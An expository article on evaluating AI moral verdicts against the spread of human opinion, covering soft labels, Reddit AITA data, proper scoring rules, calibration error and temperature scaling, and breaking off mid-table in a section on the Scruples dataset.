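# Scoring AI Moral Judgments Against the Spread of Human Opinion

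## Moral verdicts, divided opinion and what a percentage can mean

Researchers usually test an AI system's moral judgments against an answer key. People read short cases and judge whether someone acted wrongly, and the researchers record one correct answer for each case. But people often disagree about such cases, so some researchers now score AI systems against the whole spread of human answers. They borrow their tools from forecasting, which has a similar problem because a single dry day can't prove a 70% chance of rain wrong.

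A verdict, in what follows, is a judgment that an act is acceptable or unacceptable, or a rating of how wrong it is. An opinion distribution is the share of a named population that gives each possible verdict on a case. One example will serve throughout. A person is a millionaire and has not told their partner. The dilemma is a real one, from an internet forum, and Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, quote the title of the post. Suppose that 100 people read the story, and that 70 call the silence acceptable and 30 call it unacceptable. (These numbers are invented.)

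### Majority labels and soft labels

Someone building a dataset can record this result as a majority label, which keeps only the most common verdict ("acceptable"), or as a soft label, which keeps the share of people who gave each verdict (0.7 and 0.3).

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, describes how machine learning came to rely on a single "gold" label per item, typically the majority vote. This works well when nearly everyone agrees, as on whether a photograph contains a bird, but badly for questions like whether a comment is toxic. Some disagreement on such questions is error, such as a lapse of attention, but Plank argues that much of it is not, because the item may be ambiguous or have more than one reasonable answer. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views cannot all hold. That word choice is contentious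 for moral verdicts, since many people think one side of a moral dispute is simply mistaken.

*Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), a paper on how listeners classify the emotion in a recorded voice, lists three problems with majority labels: minority answers disappear, the size of the majority is hidden, and a tie needs some outside rule to break it. In the millionaire case, the label drops 30 people's answers. A case that 99 of 100 readers approve of gets the same label as one that 51 approve of. At 50–50 the builder has to toss a coin or do something equivalent, and a model that gives the losing answer then counts as wrong although half the readers agree with it.

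The choice of label also affects which model looks better. If one model puts 99% on "acceptable" and another puts 70% on it, both pass against the majority label, but only the second matches the soft label. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, make this point about a 60–40 split, where a model that confidently predicts the majority may score higher on accuracy and still match people worse. They also trained classifiers on each kind of label, using photographs, politeness ratings and questions about whether one sentence follows from another. On their measure of distance, soft labels cut the gap between the predictions and the human distribution by about a third on average, with no significant loss of accuracy. None of the three datasets was about morality. Singh and colleagues also argue that when people legitimately disagree, the distribution is the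 correct target and not a noisy estimate of one. Whether this applies to a moral question depends largely on whether the disagreement is legitimate.

A more ordinary weakness of soft labels is that they are imprecise when there are few votes. If the 100 readers are a random sample of some larger population, the standard error on the 70% is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so the population's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. Many datasets have far fewer votes per case. The median is eight in *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021), a collection of forum stories. If eight people are drawn at random from a population in which 30% would say "unacceptable", there is a 6% chance that most of the eight will say it and a 14% chance of a tie.

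### Where the verdicts come from

Researchers can pay people to judge cases, or they can gather verdicts that people have already given for their own reasons. The main source of such verdicts is r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum started in 2013. According to *A history of the advice genre on Reddit*, Reddit reported it as the site's most-viewed community in 2022. Chen and colleagues recently put its traffic at 2.8 million visitors a week.

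A poster describes a conflict from their own life and asks whether they were in the wrong, or would be if they went ahead with a plan. Commenters reply with one of five tags, usually followed by their reasons:

- YTA ("you're the asshole"): the poster is at fault.
- NTA ("not the asshole"): the poster is not at fault and the other party is.
- ESH ("everyone sucks here"): both sides are at fault.
- NAH ("no assholes here"): nobody is at fault.
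- INFO: the story leaves out something that would settle the matter.

AI researchers have adopted the tags more or less unchanged. The prompts in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) include these definitions and an instruction to the language model to choose one tag.

Readers can also vote each comment up or down. After 18 hours, a bot attaches an official verdict to the post. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022) explains that this verdict is whatever tag the top-scoring comment contains. The official verdict is therefore an odd sort of majority label, because it records the most popular single comment, which may have scored highest because it was posted early. *amitheasshole flairs* reports bot data from November 2022 to early April 2023, in which the top comment went up 14.5 minutes after the post on average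 and 72% of official verdicts were NTA.

Anyone who wants an opinion distribution has to ignore the official verdict and count the tags in the comments. Chen and colleagues did this for 135 posts and 54,827 verdicts. They counted comments rather than upvotes, partly because upvotes accumulate on the side that is already ahead. They then merged YTA with ESH as "at fault" and NTA with NAH as "not at fault", and dropped INFO. The merger hides whether readers blamed anyone else. Of the 70 readers who find the millionaire's silence acceptable, for example, 50 might blame the partner and 20 might blame nobody. Chen and colleagues also deliberately chose divided cases. In 105 of their 135 posts, the smaller side had between 30% and 50% of the verdicts, so their collection is useful for studying disagreement but doesn't show how common it is. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*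 (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) is a better source for that, with an analysis of 369,161 posts and 11 million comments. When the deed was the poster's own, an average of 31% of verdicts went against them. The invented 70/30 split is therefore close to the forum's average, although that average mixes lopsided cases with contested ones.

The people behind these numbers are not representative of humanity. In August 2019 a journalist surveyed over 15,000 of the forum's users for VICE's *On Reddit's 'Am I the Asshole?'*, with help from the moderators. About 68% lived in North America, over 80% were white, 77% were between 18 and 34, and roughly three quarters placed themselves left of centre. Only 3.4% were 45 or older. The survey is old and its respondents volunteered. Just over half of them had never posted or commented, so the survey describes the forum's readers more than the people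 whose tags end up in datasets.

Commenters also don't judge independently, so a tally from a public thread partly reflects people's reactions to one another. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (Goglia, Vega and Gandelli, 2025) compared comments from before and after the official verdict appeared in more than 6,000 threads. Later commenters tended to stay on the same side as the verdict, for or against the poster, but moved away from the exact tag. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in a randomised experiment with 2,159 people. When people had no information about others' judgments, 5.3% of their own judgments weakened on a second look, meaning that they changed their verdict or lost confidence in it. When they first saw how the forum had divided, 15.9% did.

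Yudkin and colleagues ran a partial check on how much this matters. They asked 510 Americans, a sample matched to the census, to describe a time they had worried about being in the wrong, and had other participants rate how wrong the behaviour was. Across 29 types of dilemma, the types that the forum condemned more often were also the ones that the raters found more wrong (a correlation of 0.68). This suggests that the forum's "asshole" verdicts reflect how wrong an act is, even though the word sounds like a judgment of character. But the check doesn't show that the forum's percentages match the public's, because the correlation would be just as high if the forum were 20 points harsher on every type. It also didn't reach beyond the United States. A soft label from the forum is therefore best read as the opinion of the forum's commenters.

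### What people judge right and what is right

The claim that 70 of these 100 readers find the silence acceptable is descriptive, while the claim that the silence is acceptable is normative. In *Morality*, Barrett (2026) explains that the word "morality" refers to what people judge to be good or bad when used descriptively, and to what actually is good or bad when used normatively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* gives a practical test. An outsider can accept a description of a group's morality without drawing any conclusion about how to behave, but anyone who accepts a normative account is committed to regarding some conduct as immoral, possibly including their own. A reader can therefore accept the 70/30 count without knowing whether to tell their own partner about the money.

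Philosophers disagree about how different the two kinds of claim are. Some moral realists, as Barrett notes, hold that moral facts are independent of what anyone thinks, so a whole community could be wrong. Others, in a tradition going back to the sociologist Émile Durkheim, hold that morality is whatever people agree on. Even the second view helps little with the millionaire example, because people don't agree about it.

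### Three readings of "70%"

A bare percentage makes it easy to confuse a moral verdict with a description of opinion. The plainest reading of "70% acceptable" is as an opinion share, meaning that 70 of these 100 readers approve. That description means little until someone names the population.

The same figure can also express a moral credence, the probability that someone assigns to a moral claim being correct. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) ask how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is true, and they weigh the theories by these credences. Suppose a reader is 70% confident in the view that money is a private matter and 30% confident in the view that partners owe each other full disclosure. Her credence that the silence is acceptable is 0.7, a figure she reached without polling anyone.

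Lastly, 70% can be how often a model gives a particular answer. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Under repeated sampling, a researcher asks the question many times and treats the answers as a distribution. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) prompts the model once for every human judgment of a dilemma, then takes the difference between the human and model shares of "acceptable" answers. In the example of the 100 readers, 70 "acceptable" answers out of 100 prompts would give a difference of zero, and 100 would give a difference of 0.3.

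Any of these can be true without the others. If all 100 readers have a credence of 0.7 that the silence is acceptable, and each gives the verdict they think likelier, the vote is 100 to 0. If 70 readers are certain that it is acceptable and 30 are certain that it is not, the vote is 70/30, but nobody's credence is 0.7. Among real commenters, the vote split and confidence are also only loosely related. Chen and colleagues classified how certain each comment sounded and found that the majority usually sounded surer when the minority was smaller than about 30%, but that either side could sound surer near an even split.

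How often a model gives a verdict can also differ from how many people share it and how confident someone is that it is right. The model might answer "acceptable" in 70 of 100 runs about an act that 95 of 100 people condemn and a careful philosopher is almost sure is wrong. If an engineer turns off the randomness in its answers, the model may answer "acceptable" every time, even though neither people's opinions nor the ethics of the case have changed.

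It also matters whether the researcher asked for the model's own verdict, which is its answer about what is right, or for an opinion forecast, which is its stated estimate of how a population divides. A model can answer "unacceptable" to the first question and "70% of these readers would call it acceptable" to the second without contradicting itself. Forecasts can also be ambiguous. Lourie and colleagues point out the same problem in the probabilities that a classifier attaches to its labels, where 0.5 could mean an even chance that everyone picks a label, or certainty that half of them do. In the millionaire case, 0.7 might mean that the readers are probably unanimous, or that they are certainly split.

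Researchers differ over which of these quantities a test should score. Some want models to predict opinion, and would grade the predictions with the scoring rules that forecasters use. Others want a model's own answers to reproduce human variety, which is called distributional alignment. If 70% of people judge an act acceptable, about 70 of 100 runs should do the same. Others distinguish agreement with people from moral correctness. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), for instance, argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that no benchmark can measure whether a system is ethical, and that researchers should talk about values instead and specify whose they mean. Some would put less weight on the verdict, and score the model's reasons for it or whether it falls within the range of reasonable answers.

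## How scoring rules and calibration work when people disagree

If a model forecasts that 70% of readers will call the millionaire's silence acceptable, no single reader's verdict can prove the forecast wrong, just as one dry day can't disprove a 70% chance of rain. Forecasters therefore use a scoring rule, a formula that compares the forecast with one verdict at a time and gives each comparison a number. The model's score is the average of these numbers over many verdicts.

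With some scoring formulas, a forecaster can get a better score by exaggerating. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Glenn Brier, who published a formula for weather forecasts in 1950, with the first attempt to prevent this. *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2007) defines a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution she believes the outcomes follow. The rule is strictly proper if no other report does as well.

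### The Brier score

Let q be the forecast share of "acceptable" verdicts, and let y be 1 when a reader answers "acceptable" and 0 when they answer "unacceptable". The Brier score is (q − y)², and lower is better. If 70 of 100 readers answer "acceptable", a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 on each of them and 0.49 on each of the other 30, for an average of 0.21.

Now let p be the true share. A randomly chosen reader approves with probability p, so the expected score is

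p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Multiplying this out gives q² − 2pq + p, which is the same as

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The second term depends on how divided the readers are, and for a 70/30 split it is 0.21. A forecast of 0.5 adds 0.04, for a total of 0.25, while a forecast of 1 adds 0.09, for a total of 0.30. A model that is certain everyone will approve therefore scores worse than one that forecasts 0.5, even though it picked the majority's side.

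Because of the second term, even a perfect forecast of a divided case scores above zero. The best possible expected score is 0.25 for a 50/50 case and about 0.01 for a 99/1 case, so a model can look good because its test contained many one-sided cases. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they come from exactly the same set of situations.

Researchers who know the true share can drop the second term and score only (q − p)². A perfect forecast then scores zero, and models tested on the same cases keep the same ranking. Papers call both versions the "Brier score". When there are more than two verdicts, as with the forum's five tags, the usual formula adds up the squared errors for all of them. With two verdicts, this formula doubles every figure above, so 0.21 becomes 0.42.

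These rules are designed for forecasts of opinion, and they penalize a model's own verdicts heavily. Suppose 70% of readers answer "acceptable", and a model gives the same answer in 70 of 100 runs. If a researcher scores each of the model's answers as a forecast of 1 or 0, it will differ from a random reader's verdict 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). The expected Brier score is therefore 0.42, twice the score of a stated 70%. The researcher can avoid this by first combining the 100 answers into a single forecast of 0.7.

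### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score, which Waghmare and Ziegel trace to a 1952 paper by Good, uses only the probability that the forecast gave to the verdict that the reader actually gave. It is −ln q for a reader who approves and −ln(1 − q) for one who doesn't, and again lower is better. The expected score is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of the expected log score with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q). It is negative when q is below p, zero when q equals p and positive when q is above p, so this rule is strictly proper too. For a 70/30 split, the expected score is about 0.61 at q = 0.7, 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.93 at q = 0.95. As with the Brier score, part of each total reflects the readers' disagreement. Here that part is 0.61, the entropy of the split. The rest is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a forecast distribution is from the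 true one.

The two rules differ most in how they treat near-certainty. A 95% forecast has a Brier score of 0.27, only slightly worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast, but its logarithmic score is a third worse than the 50% forecast's. At 100%, a single reader who disapproves makes the logarithmic score infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by setting a smallest allowed probability, but that arbitrary number can then outweigh everything else in the score. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with the language model GPT-4o-mini in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, a study of how people rate the severity of cyberbullying. On 97% of comments, the probabilities they could read from the model left out at least one of the three possible ratings, so they relied on other measures for that model.

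The rules can also rank two models differently. If the true share is 70%, a forecast of 89% does better than a forecast of 50% on the Brier score (0.246 against 0.250) but worse on the logarithmic score (0.74 against 0.69), where lower is better on both. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that more data doesn't remove such differences in ranking when the forecasters are imperfect, so the researcher has to decide which errors matter. A researcher who thinks the worst error is overlooking a minority altogether has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score.

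### Absolute error and accuracy

A more obvious score for a forecast is its absolute error, |q − y|. The expected absolute error against single verdicts is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. When p is 0.7, this is 0.7 − 0.4q, which falls as q rises. The best forecast is therefore 100%, and a model that honestly reports 70% gets a worse score.

| Forecast, when 70% approve | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Absolute error against single verdicts | Absolute error against the known share |
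|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Gneiting and Raftery discuss the same fault in the linear score, which rewards a forecaster in proportion to the probability placed on the outcome. When there are two possible verdicts, this score equals one minus the absolute error.

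The last column of the table shows that absolute error is harmless when the researcher knows the true share and compares the forecast with it. Absolute error can still favor a wrong forecast when the researcher estimates the share from a few votes, because expected absolute error is lowest at the median of the possible estimates. When 70% of a population approves, the median result among eight randomly chosen readers is six approvals, so a forecast of 75% has a lower expected error than a forecast of 70%. The median number of votes per case in *SCRUPLES* is eight, so this problem arises in practice, although the distortion is far smaller than with single verdicts.

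Accuracy has a different weakness, which is that many dishonest forecasts, such as 99% in the millionaire case, get the same expected score as an honest one. Gneiting and Raftery therefore classify it as proper, because no forecast has a better expected score than an honest one, but not strictly proper.

### Calibration and resolution

A proper score combines two qualities, calibration and resolution, that a researcher may want to examine separately. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model forecasts 70% approval for many dilemmas, and 70% of all the verdicts on those dilemmas are approvals, the model is calibrated at that level. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate dilemmas where people tend to approve from those where they don't.

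A model can be perfectly calibrated with no resolution. For example, there might be ten dilemmas with the same number of verdicts on each, where 90% of people approve on five and 10% approve on the other five. Half of all the verdicts are approvals, so a model that forecasts 50% every time is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.25, while a model that forecasts the true shares scores 0.09. The same problem could arise with the forum data, where Yudkin and colleagues found that 31% of verdicts on average went against the poster. A model that ignored every story and always predicted that 31% would blame the poster would be about right on average, but its forecasts would be useless for telling one story from another.

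In Waghmare and Ziegel's general formula, the expected score equals miscalibration, minus resolution, plus a term for the overall uncertainty of the outcomes. In the ten-dilemma example, the uncertainty term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for every model, and the other two terms are as follows.

| Forecasts for the 90/10 and the 10/90 dilemmas | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
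| 70% and 30% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 90% and 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.73 |

The model in the bottom row has its forecasts reversed and gets by far the worst score. But its resolution is as high as any other model's, because its forecasts still separate the two kinds of dilemma. An engineer who noticed the pattern could make the model perfect by swapping its 10% and 90% forecasts. Relabelling can't make the model in the top row perfect, because it gives the same answer for both kinds. Adjusting a finished model's probabilities can correct miscalibration, but it can't add information that the forecasts lack.

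### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration in machine learning is expected calibration error, or ECE. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, set out how it works. For each case, the researcher takes the model's most probable answer and the probability attached to it, which counts as the model's confidence. The researcher then sorts the cases into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers that were correct, and averages the gaps:

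ECE = Σ (cases in the bin ÷ all cases) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

If a model is about 90% confident in each of its answers to 100 quiz questions and gets 90 right, those answers add nothing to its calibration error. This makes sense for a quiz, where each answer is right or wrong. When people disagree, researchers have commonly treated the majority label as correct, but Baan and colleagues show that calibration error then penalises the best possible forecast.

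If readers split 70/30 in favour of "acceptable" on each of ten dilemmas, a model that forecasts 70% every time matches the spread of opinion exactly. Scored against the majority label, its accuracy is 100% but its confidence is 70%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.30. A model that puts 100% on "acceptable" every time has an ECE of zero. The first model does better on the Brier score against individual readers' verdicts, where lower is better, scoring 0.21 to the second model's 0.30.

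Baan and colleagues confirmed this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They compared RoBERTa, a language model they had trained for the task, with an "oracle" that reported the share of people who chose each answer. The oracle's ECE was 0.25 and RoBERTa's was 0.14, so by this measure RoBERTa was better calibrated, even though it chose the majority answer only 74% of the time and the oracle described people's judgments perfectly. The oracle's top answer always matches the majority, so its ECE is the average share of people outside the majority, here a quarter. The pairs in ChaosNLI were chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them, so the penalty would be smaller on more ordinary material.

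As a replacement, Baan and colleagues propose three measures that compare the model with people case by case. One checks whether the model ranks the possible answers in the same order as people do, and another compares how spread out the two distributions are. The strictest, DistCE, is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in share. When there are only two possible verdicts, DistCE equals the absolute error against the known human share. Baan and colleagues call DistCE a proper scoring rule, but that is only safe when the human shares are well estimated, as they are with 100 people per case. Against single verdicts, DistCE rewards exaggeration, as absolute error does.

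Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, keep ECE but change the reference. They replace the majority label with the answer of one randomly chosen annotator and average the result over 100 such draws. An oracle that forecasts 70% then matches the drawn answer about 70% of the time and is correctly rated as calibrated. This version still ignores resolution, so the ten-dilemma model that always forecasts 50% would pass. Tao and colleagues therefore also report the Brier and logarithmic scores.

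Their results include a case where these measures conflict. On photographs each labelled by about 51 people, one adjustment method had the lowest ECE, 0.7%, while another had 4.3%. The method with the higher ECE had a slightly better Brier score (0.112 against 0.115) but a slightly worse logarithmic score (0.363 against 0.340), so the two proper scores rank the methods differently.

### Temperature scaling and what it aims at

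Language models and other classifiers often put too much probability on their top answer. The standard fix is temperature scaling. A classifier computes a raw score for each possible answer, then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before the conversion. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. With two possible answers, a temperature of 3.5 turns a forecast of 95% into 70%, 99% into 79%, and 60% into 53%. The ranking of the answers doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same.

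The engineer usually picks the temperature that gives the best logarithmic score on held-out cases. That score is proper, which means it encourages honest forecasts, but only of the outcome the researcher feeds into it. If the outcomes are majority labels, the honest forecast is the probability that the majority will say "acceptable". When only 70% of people approve, that probability is still almost 100% for a very large panel and about 93% for panels of eight, with ties thrown out.

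Tao and colleagues used an artificial example to show what can happen when a model is calibrated to majority labels. They generated points in three clusters, with unanimous labels in the outer two and a 70/30 split in the middle one, and trained a small network on the majority labels. Temperature scaling on those labels gave a temperature of 0.62, which made the network more confident. This improved calibration against the majority labels, with expected calibration error (ECE) falling from 3.25% to 1.11%, but worsened it against the labels of random annotators, with ECE rising from 6.26% to 9.64%.

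On real data the same procedure usually helps, but it sets the temperature too low. For the photographs, fitting to majority labels gave a temperature of 2.03 and an ECE against random annotators of 4.3%, while fitting to the annotators' full distributions gave a temperature of 3.18 and an ECE of 1.5%. On ChaosNLI, a large version of RoBERTa started with an ECE of 27.8%, which temperature scaling reduced to 10.6% with majority labels and 3.2% with the human distributions. Tao and colleagues also tried more flexible adjustments fitted to majority labels. These did no better on ChaosNLI than the single temperature, which suggests that the main problem was fitting to majority labels. The same comparisons on two sets of skin-lesion images gave similar results, but the researchers simulated the dermatologists from a table of typical confusions, so those results are little evidence of how real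 experts disagree.

A single temperature is a crude correction even with the right target, because it also flattens the forecasts for cases on which everyone agrees. Baan and colleagues saw this when they tested temperature scaling using majority labels. Scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from the human distribution fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. There were fewer badly wrong forecasts, but also fewer that were almost exactly right. For comparison with a good result, Baan and colleagues built two stand-in forecasters, each from 20 of the 100 human votes on every case. The two had nearly identical patterns of error, and RoBERTa's pattern was far from theirs both before and after scaling.

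### Learning from one vote per case

Collecting many votes on every case is expensive. A strictly proper score reduces the number needed, because a model minimises its expected score against single random verdicts by predicting the true share of people who would give each verdict. In principle, one vote per case is enough if the model has enough different cases to learn from.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, used this to train "autoraters", language models that judge which of two chatbot answers is better. Their models wrote out a probability q that people would prefer the second answer, and for each vote y received a reward of 1 − (q − y)², which is one minus the Brier score. Li and colleagues prove that a model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true share every time, since any random variation in the number lowers that reward.

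Li and colleagues then compared two ways of using 50,000 votes. One group of models learned by reinforcement learning from 50,000 questions with a single vote each. Another learned by imitation to output the average vote on 5,000 questions with ten votes each. For Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, the mean squared distance from the preference shares was 0.076 with single votes and the Brier reward, and 0.097 with averaged votes. With a logarithmic reward it was 0.093, which they attributed to the reward's heavy penalties making training unstable. The two groups differed in training method as well as in how the votes were distributed across questions, so the comparison can't show that the distribution alone made the difference.

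A bigger reservation is that the votes came from another language model rather than from people. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash vote while playing a variety of personas, in both training and the main evaluation. In their one test on human judgments, the Gemma model matched the majority vote of three annotators 73% of the time, and GPT-4 matched it 66% of the time. That test measured whether a model picks the majority side, but not how well it predicts how people split.

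The calibration studies give better evidence that single votes are enough. In all eight combinations of dataset and model that Tao and colleagues tried, a temperature fitted to one random annotation per case did about as well as one fitted to the full distribution, with ECE never differing by more than 0.6 percentage points. Bisharat and colleagues found the same with a more flexible adjustment, which reached a Brier score of 0.146 whether they fitted it to one rating per comment or to all five. An adjustment with a few parameters pools information across thousands of cases, so it hardly matters that each case contributes little. Checking how close a model comes to the opinion distribution on a particular case still takes many votes on that case.

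### Calibrating a finished model or retraining it

If adjusting a model's probabilities works this well, retraining it on opinion distributions may be unnecessary. Bisharat and colleagues tested this on Instagram comments. Five crowd workers had rated each comment as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe, using written guidelines with examples. The study kept 9,553 comments that at least three workers considered bullying and that had a single most common severity level. All five workers chose the same level for only 4.1% of these comments. Rating the severity of an insult is closer to making a moral judgment than judging sentence pairs is, though the workers were applying a rubric rather than simply saying how wrong they found each comment.

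The researchers built eleven systems with different designs, but accuracy barely separated the best five, which all scored between 0.68 and 0.70 on agreement with the majority label. To isolate the effect of retraining, they then trained one copy of a system on majority labels and another on the distributions of workers' votes, keeping everything else the same. The table shows the first copy at each stage of a series of adjustments, followed by the second copy. The Brier score here is the summed squared distance between a system's prediction and the shares of the five workers' votes. Five votes are a noisy sample, so even a perfect model would not reach zero. The researchers estimated the lowest achievable score at 0.069.

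| Step | Brier score | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| More flexible adjustment fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Adjustment with 12 parameters fitted to the workers' distributions | 0.144 | 67% |
| Retraining on the distributions, then the same adjustment | 0.137 | 70% |

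Most of the gain came from correcting overconfidence, which required no information about how the workers had split. This doesn't contradict the artificial example of Tao and colleagues. Their network was underconfident when measured against majority labels, so scaling made it more confident, whereas the cyberbullying model was so overconfident that scaling with even a flawed target correctly lowered its confidence. Retraining added 0.007, a small gain but probably a real one, since the retrained copy also scored better in each of five repetitions with different random starting points.

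Bisharat and colleagues repeated the comparison on a dataset about irony and on one about abuse directed at chatbots. Temperature scaling achieved 63% of the possible improvement on irony and 27% on abuse, and retraining raised the totals to 67% and 32%. On the abuse data, calibration accounted for most of the improvement that any method achieved, but about two thirds of the gap remained even after retraining. The paper's description of calibration as recovering most of the gap everywhere therefore overstates the result for abuse. A model that is given only the text may be unable to close all of the remaining gap.

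Retraining did somewhat better in the autorater study. Temperature scaling reduced Gemma's squared distance from the preference shares from 0.116 to 0.084, which beat imitation training. Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward improved on temperature scaling by a further 9% for Gemma and 24% for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On ECE, temperature scaling was slightly ahead of the retrained Gemma. In both studies, temperature scaling, which takes little computation, is the sensible first step, and how much retraining adds depends on the model and the task.

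Neither method settles whose opinions the forecast describes. The irony dataset records the annotators' gender, and men and women had different majority verdicts on 26% of the items. Compared with calibration alone, retraining on the pooled distribution improved the fit from 0.212 to 0.205 for men and from 0.249 to 0.244 for women, but the gap between the groups stayed about the same. A model that gives one forecast per item can't match both groups when their opinions divide differently, even if it is well calibrated to the two combined.

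Calibration also did little to show which comments would divide people. Bisharat and colleagues checked whether the model's forecasts were more spread out on the comments that the workers disagreed about. The spread identified contested comments barely better than guessing, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it stayed near chance after calibration. Disagreement among five people is noisy, so the true relationship is probably somewhat stronger. But the models hedged on the rare unanimous comments and got their worst Brier scores there, between 0.32 and 0.34, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 on comments that split three to two.

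## The view that a moral judgment should be scored as a prediction of opinion

Some researchers think a model in a moral test should predict what people will say. The score would then not depend on whether the millionaire's silence really is acceptable.

Lourie and colleagues took this approach in Scruples, their dataset of forum stories. They distinguish two tasks in machine ethics. People must decide which norms to build into a system, and the system must be able to anticipate the norms of the communities where it operates. Scruples addresses only the second task, which the Allen Institute for AI, the dataset's host, calls descriptive ethics.

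### The case for forecasting opinion

The main attraction is that anyone can check a forecast of opinion. Two researchers who disagree about whether 70% of commenters would approve of the silence can collect another hundred verdicts, but no comparable procedure will settle whether the silence is acceptable.

Because the outcome is observable, researchers can use strictly proper scoring rules, which reward honest forecasts and penalise false certainty. A model that shifts its forecast towards the answer its developer prefers therefore scores worse on average.

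The researcher also doesn't need a moral theory to mark the answers. A utilitarian and a Kantian may disagree about what the millionaire owes their partner and still agree on how 100 readers voted. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) make a related argument for Delphi, a language model they trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments to predict how Americans would judge everyday acts. They argue that researchers who program moral principles into a machine have to choose those principles, while training it on many people's views of simple cases reduces the role of the researchers' own values, though it can't eliminate that role. They trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers look for common patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. Delphi gives a single verdict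 instead of a distribution of opinion, so Jiang and colleagues share this reason for relying on people's judgments but don't use the same scoring method.

Another practical use of opinion forecasts is to show users how contested a question is. In one story from the Scruples dataset, the poster is keeping quiet about a friend's affair and has begun to feel sorry for the friend's wife. Seven commenters blamed the poster and eight blamed the other party, so the majority label is "other". A model trained only on such labels might tell the poster not to worry, while a good opinion forecast would show that about half of the forum disagrees.

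Predictions of opinion can also help anticipate a community's reaction. A company could check how its customers are likely to judge a new refund policy, or a chatbot's developer could look for replies that users would find offensive. The model doesn't need moral views of its own to make these predictions, just as a pollster doesn't need to favor a candidate to predict an election.

### How Scruples works

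Scruples is the founding example of this approach, but it is now dated. Its stories date from November 2018 to April 2019, and Lourie and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, language models that are tiny by current standards. The dataset has 32,766 stories, which it calls anecdotes, and 626,714 judgments. The median story has eight judgments, but a few threads attracted thousands, which raises the average to 19.

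The researchers counted only direct replies to a post, to keep the votes relevant and closer to independent. They used each story as first posted, because posters often edit in response to comments and the edits could reveal the verdict. They then used software to read the tags in the comments.

A model reads the title and text of a story and gives a probability to each of five answers: the author is in the wrong, the other party is, everybody is, nobody is, or the story needs more information. The score is cross-entropy (lower is better), which here means the logarithmic score averaged over the voters on each story and then over the stories.

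Scruples also includes 10,000 "dilemmas", each a pair of short actions taken from the stories' titles. Crowd workers chose the less ethical action in each pair. In one example, all five workers thought it worse to ask a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's eggs.

### Separating a divided public from an unsure model

Lourie and colleagues changed the last step of their models so that the output shows whether a 50% forecast means that people are split or that the model's prediction of their opinion is uncertain.

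An ordinary classifier takes the exponential of each raw score to make it positive, then divides each result by their total so that they add up to 1. This discards the size of the total. The Scruples version keeps the positive numbers and uses them as the parameters, written α, of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible opinion distributions. Dividing each α by the total still gives the forecast share for each answer, and the total measures the model's confidence in those shares.

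The table shows three forecasts for a case with two possible verdicts. The numbers are invented, but the last two columns follow from the formula.

| α for each verdict | What the forecast means | Forecast share | Standard deviation of the share | Chance that ten voters all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | People are evenly split | 50% | 5 points | 0.3% |
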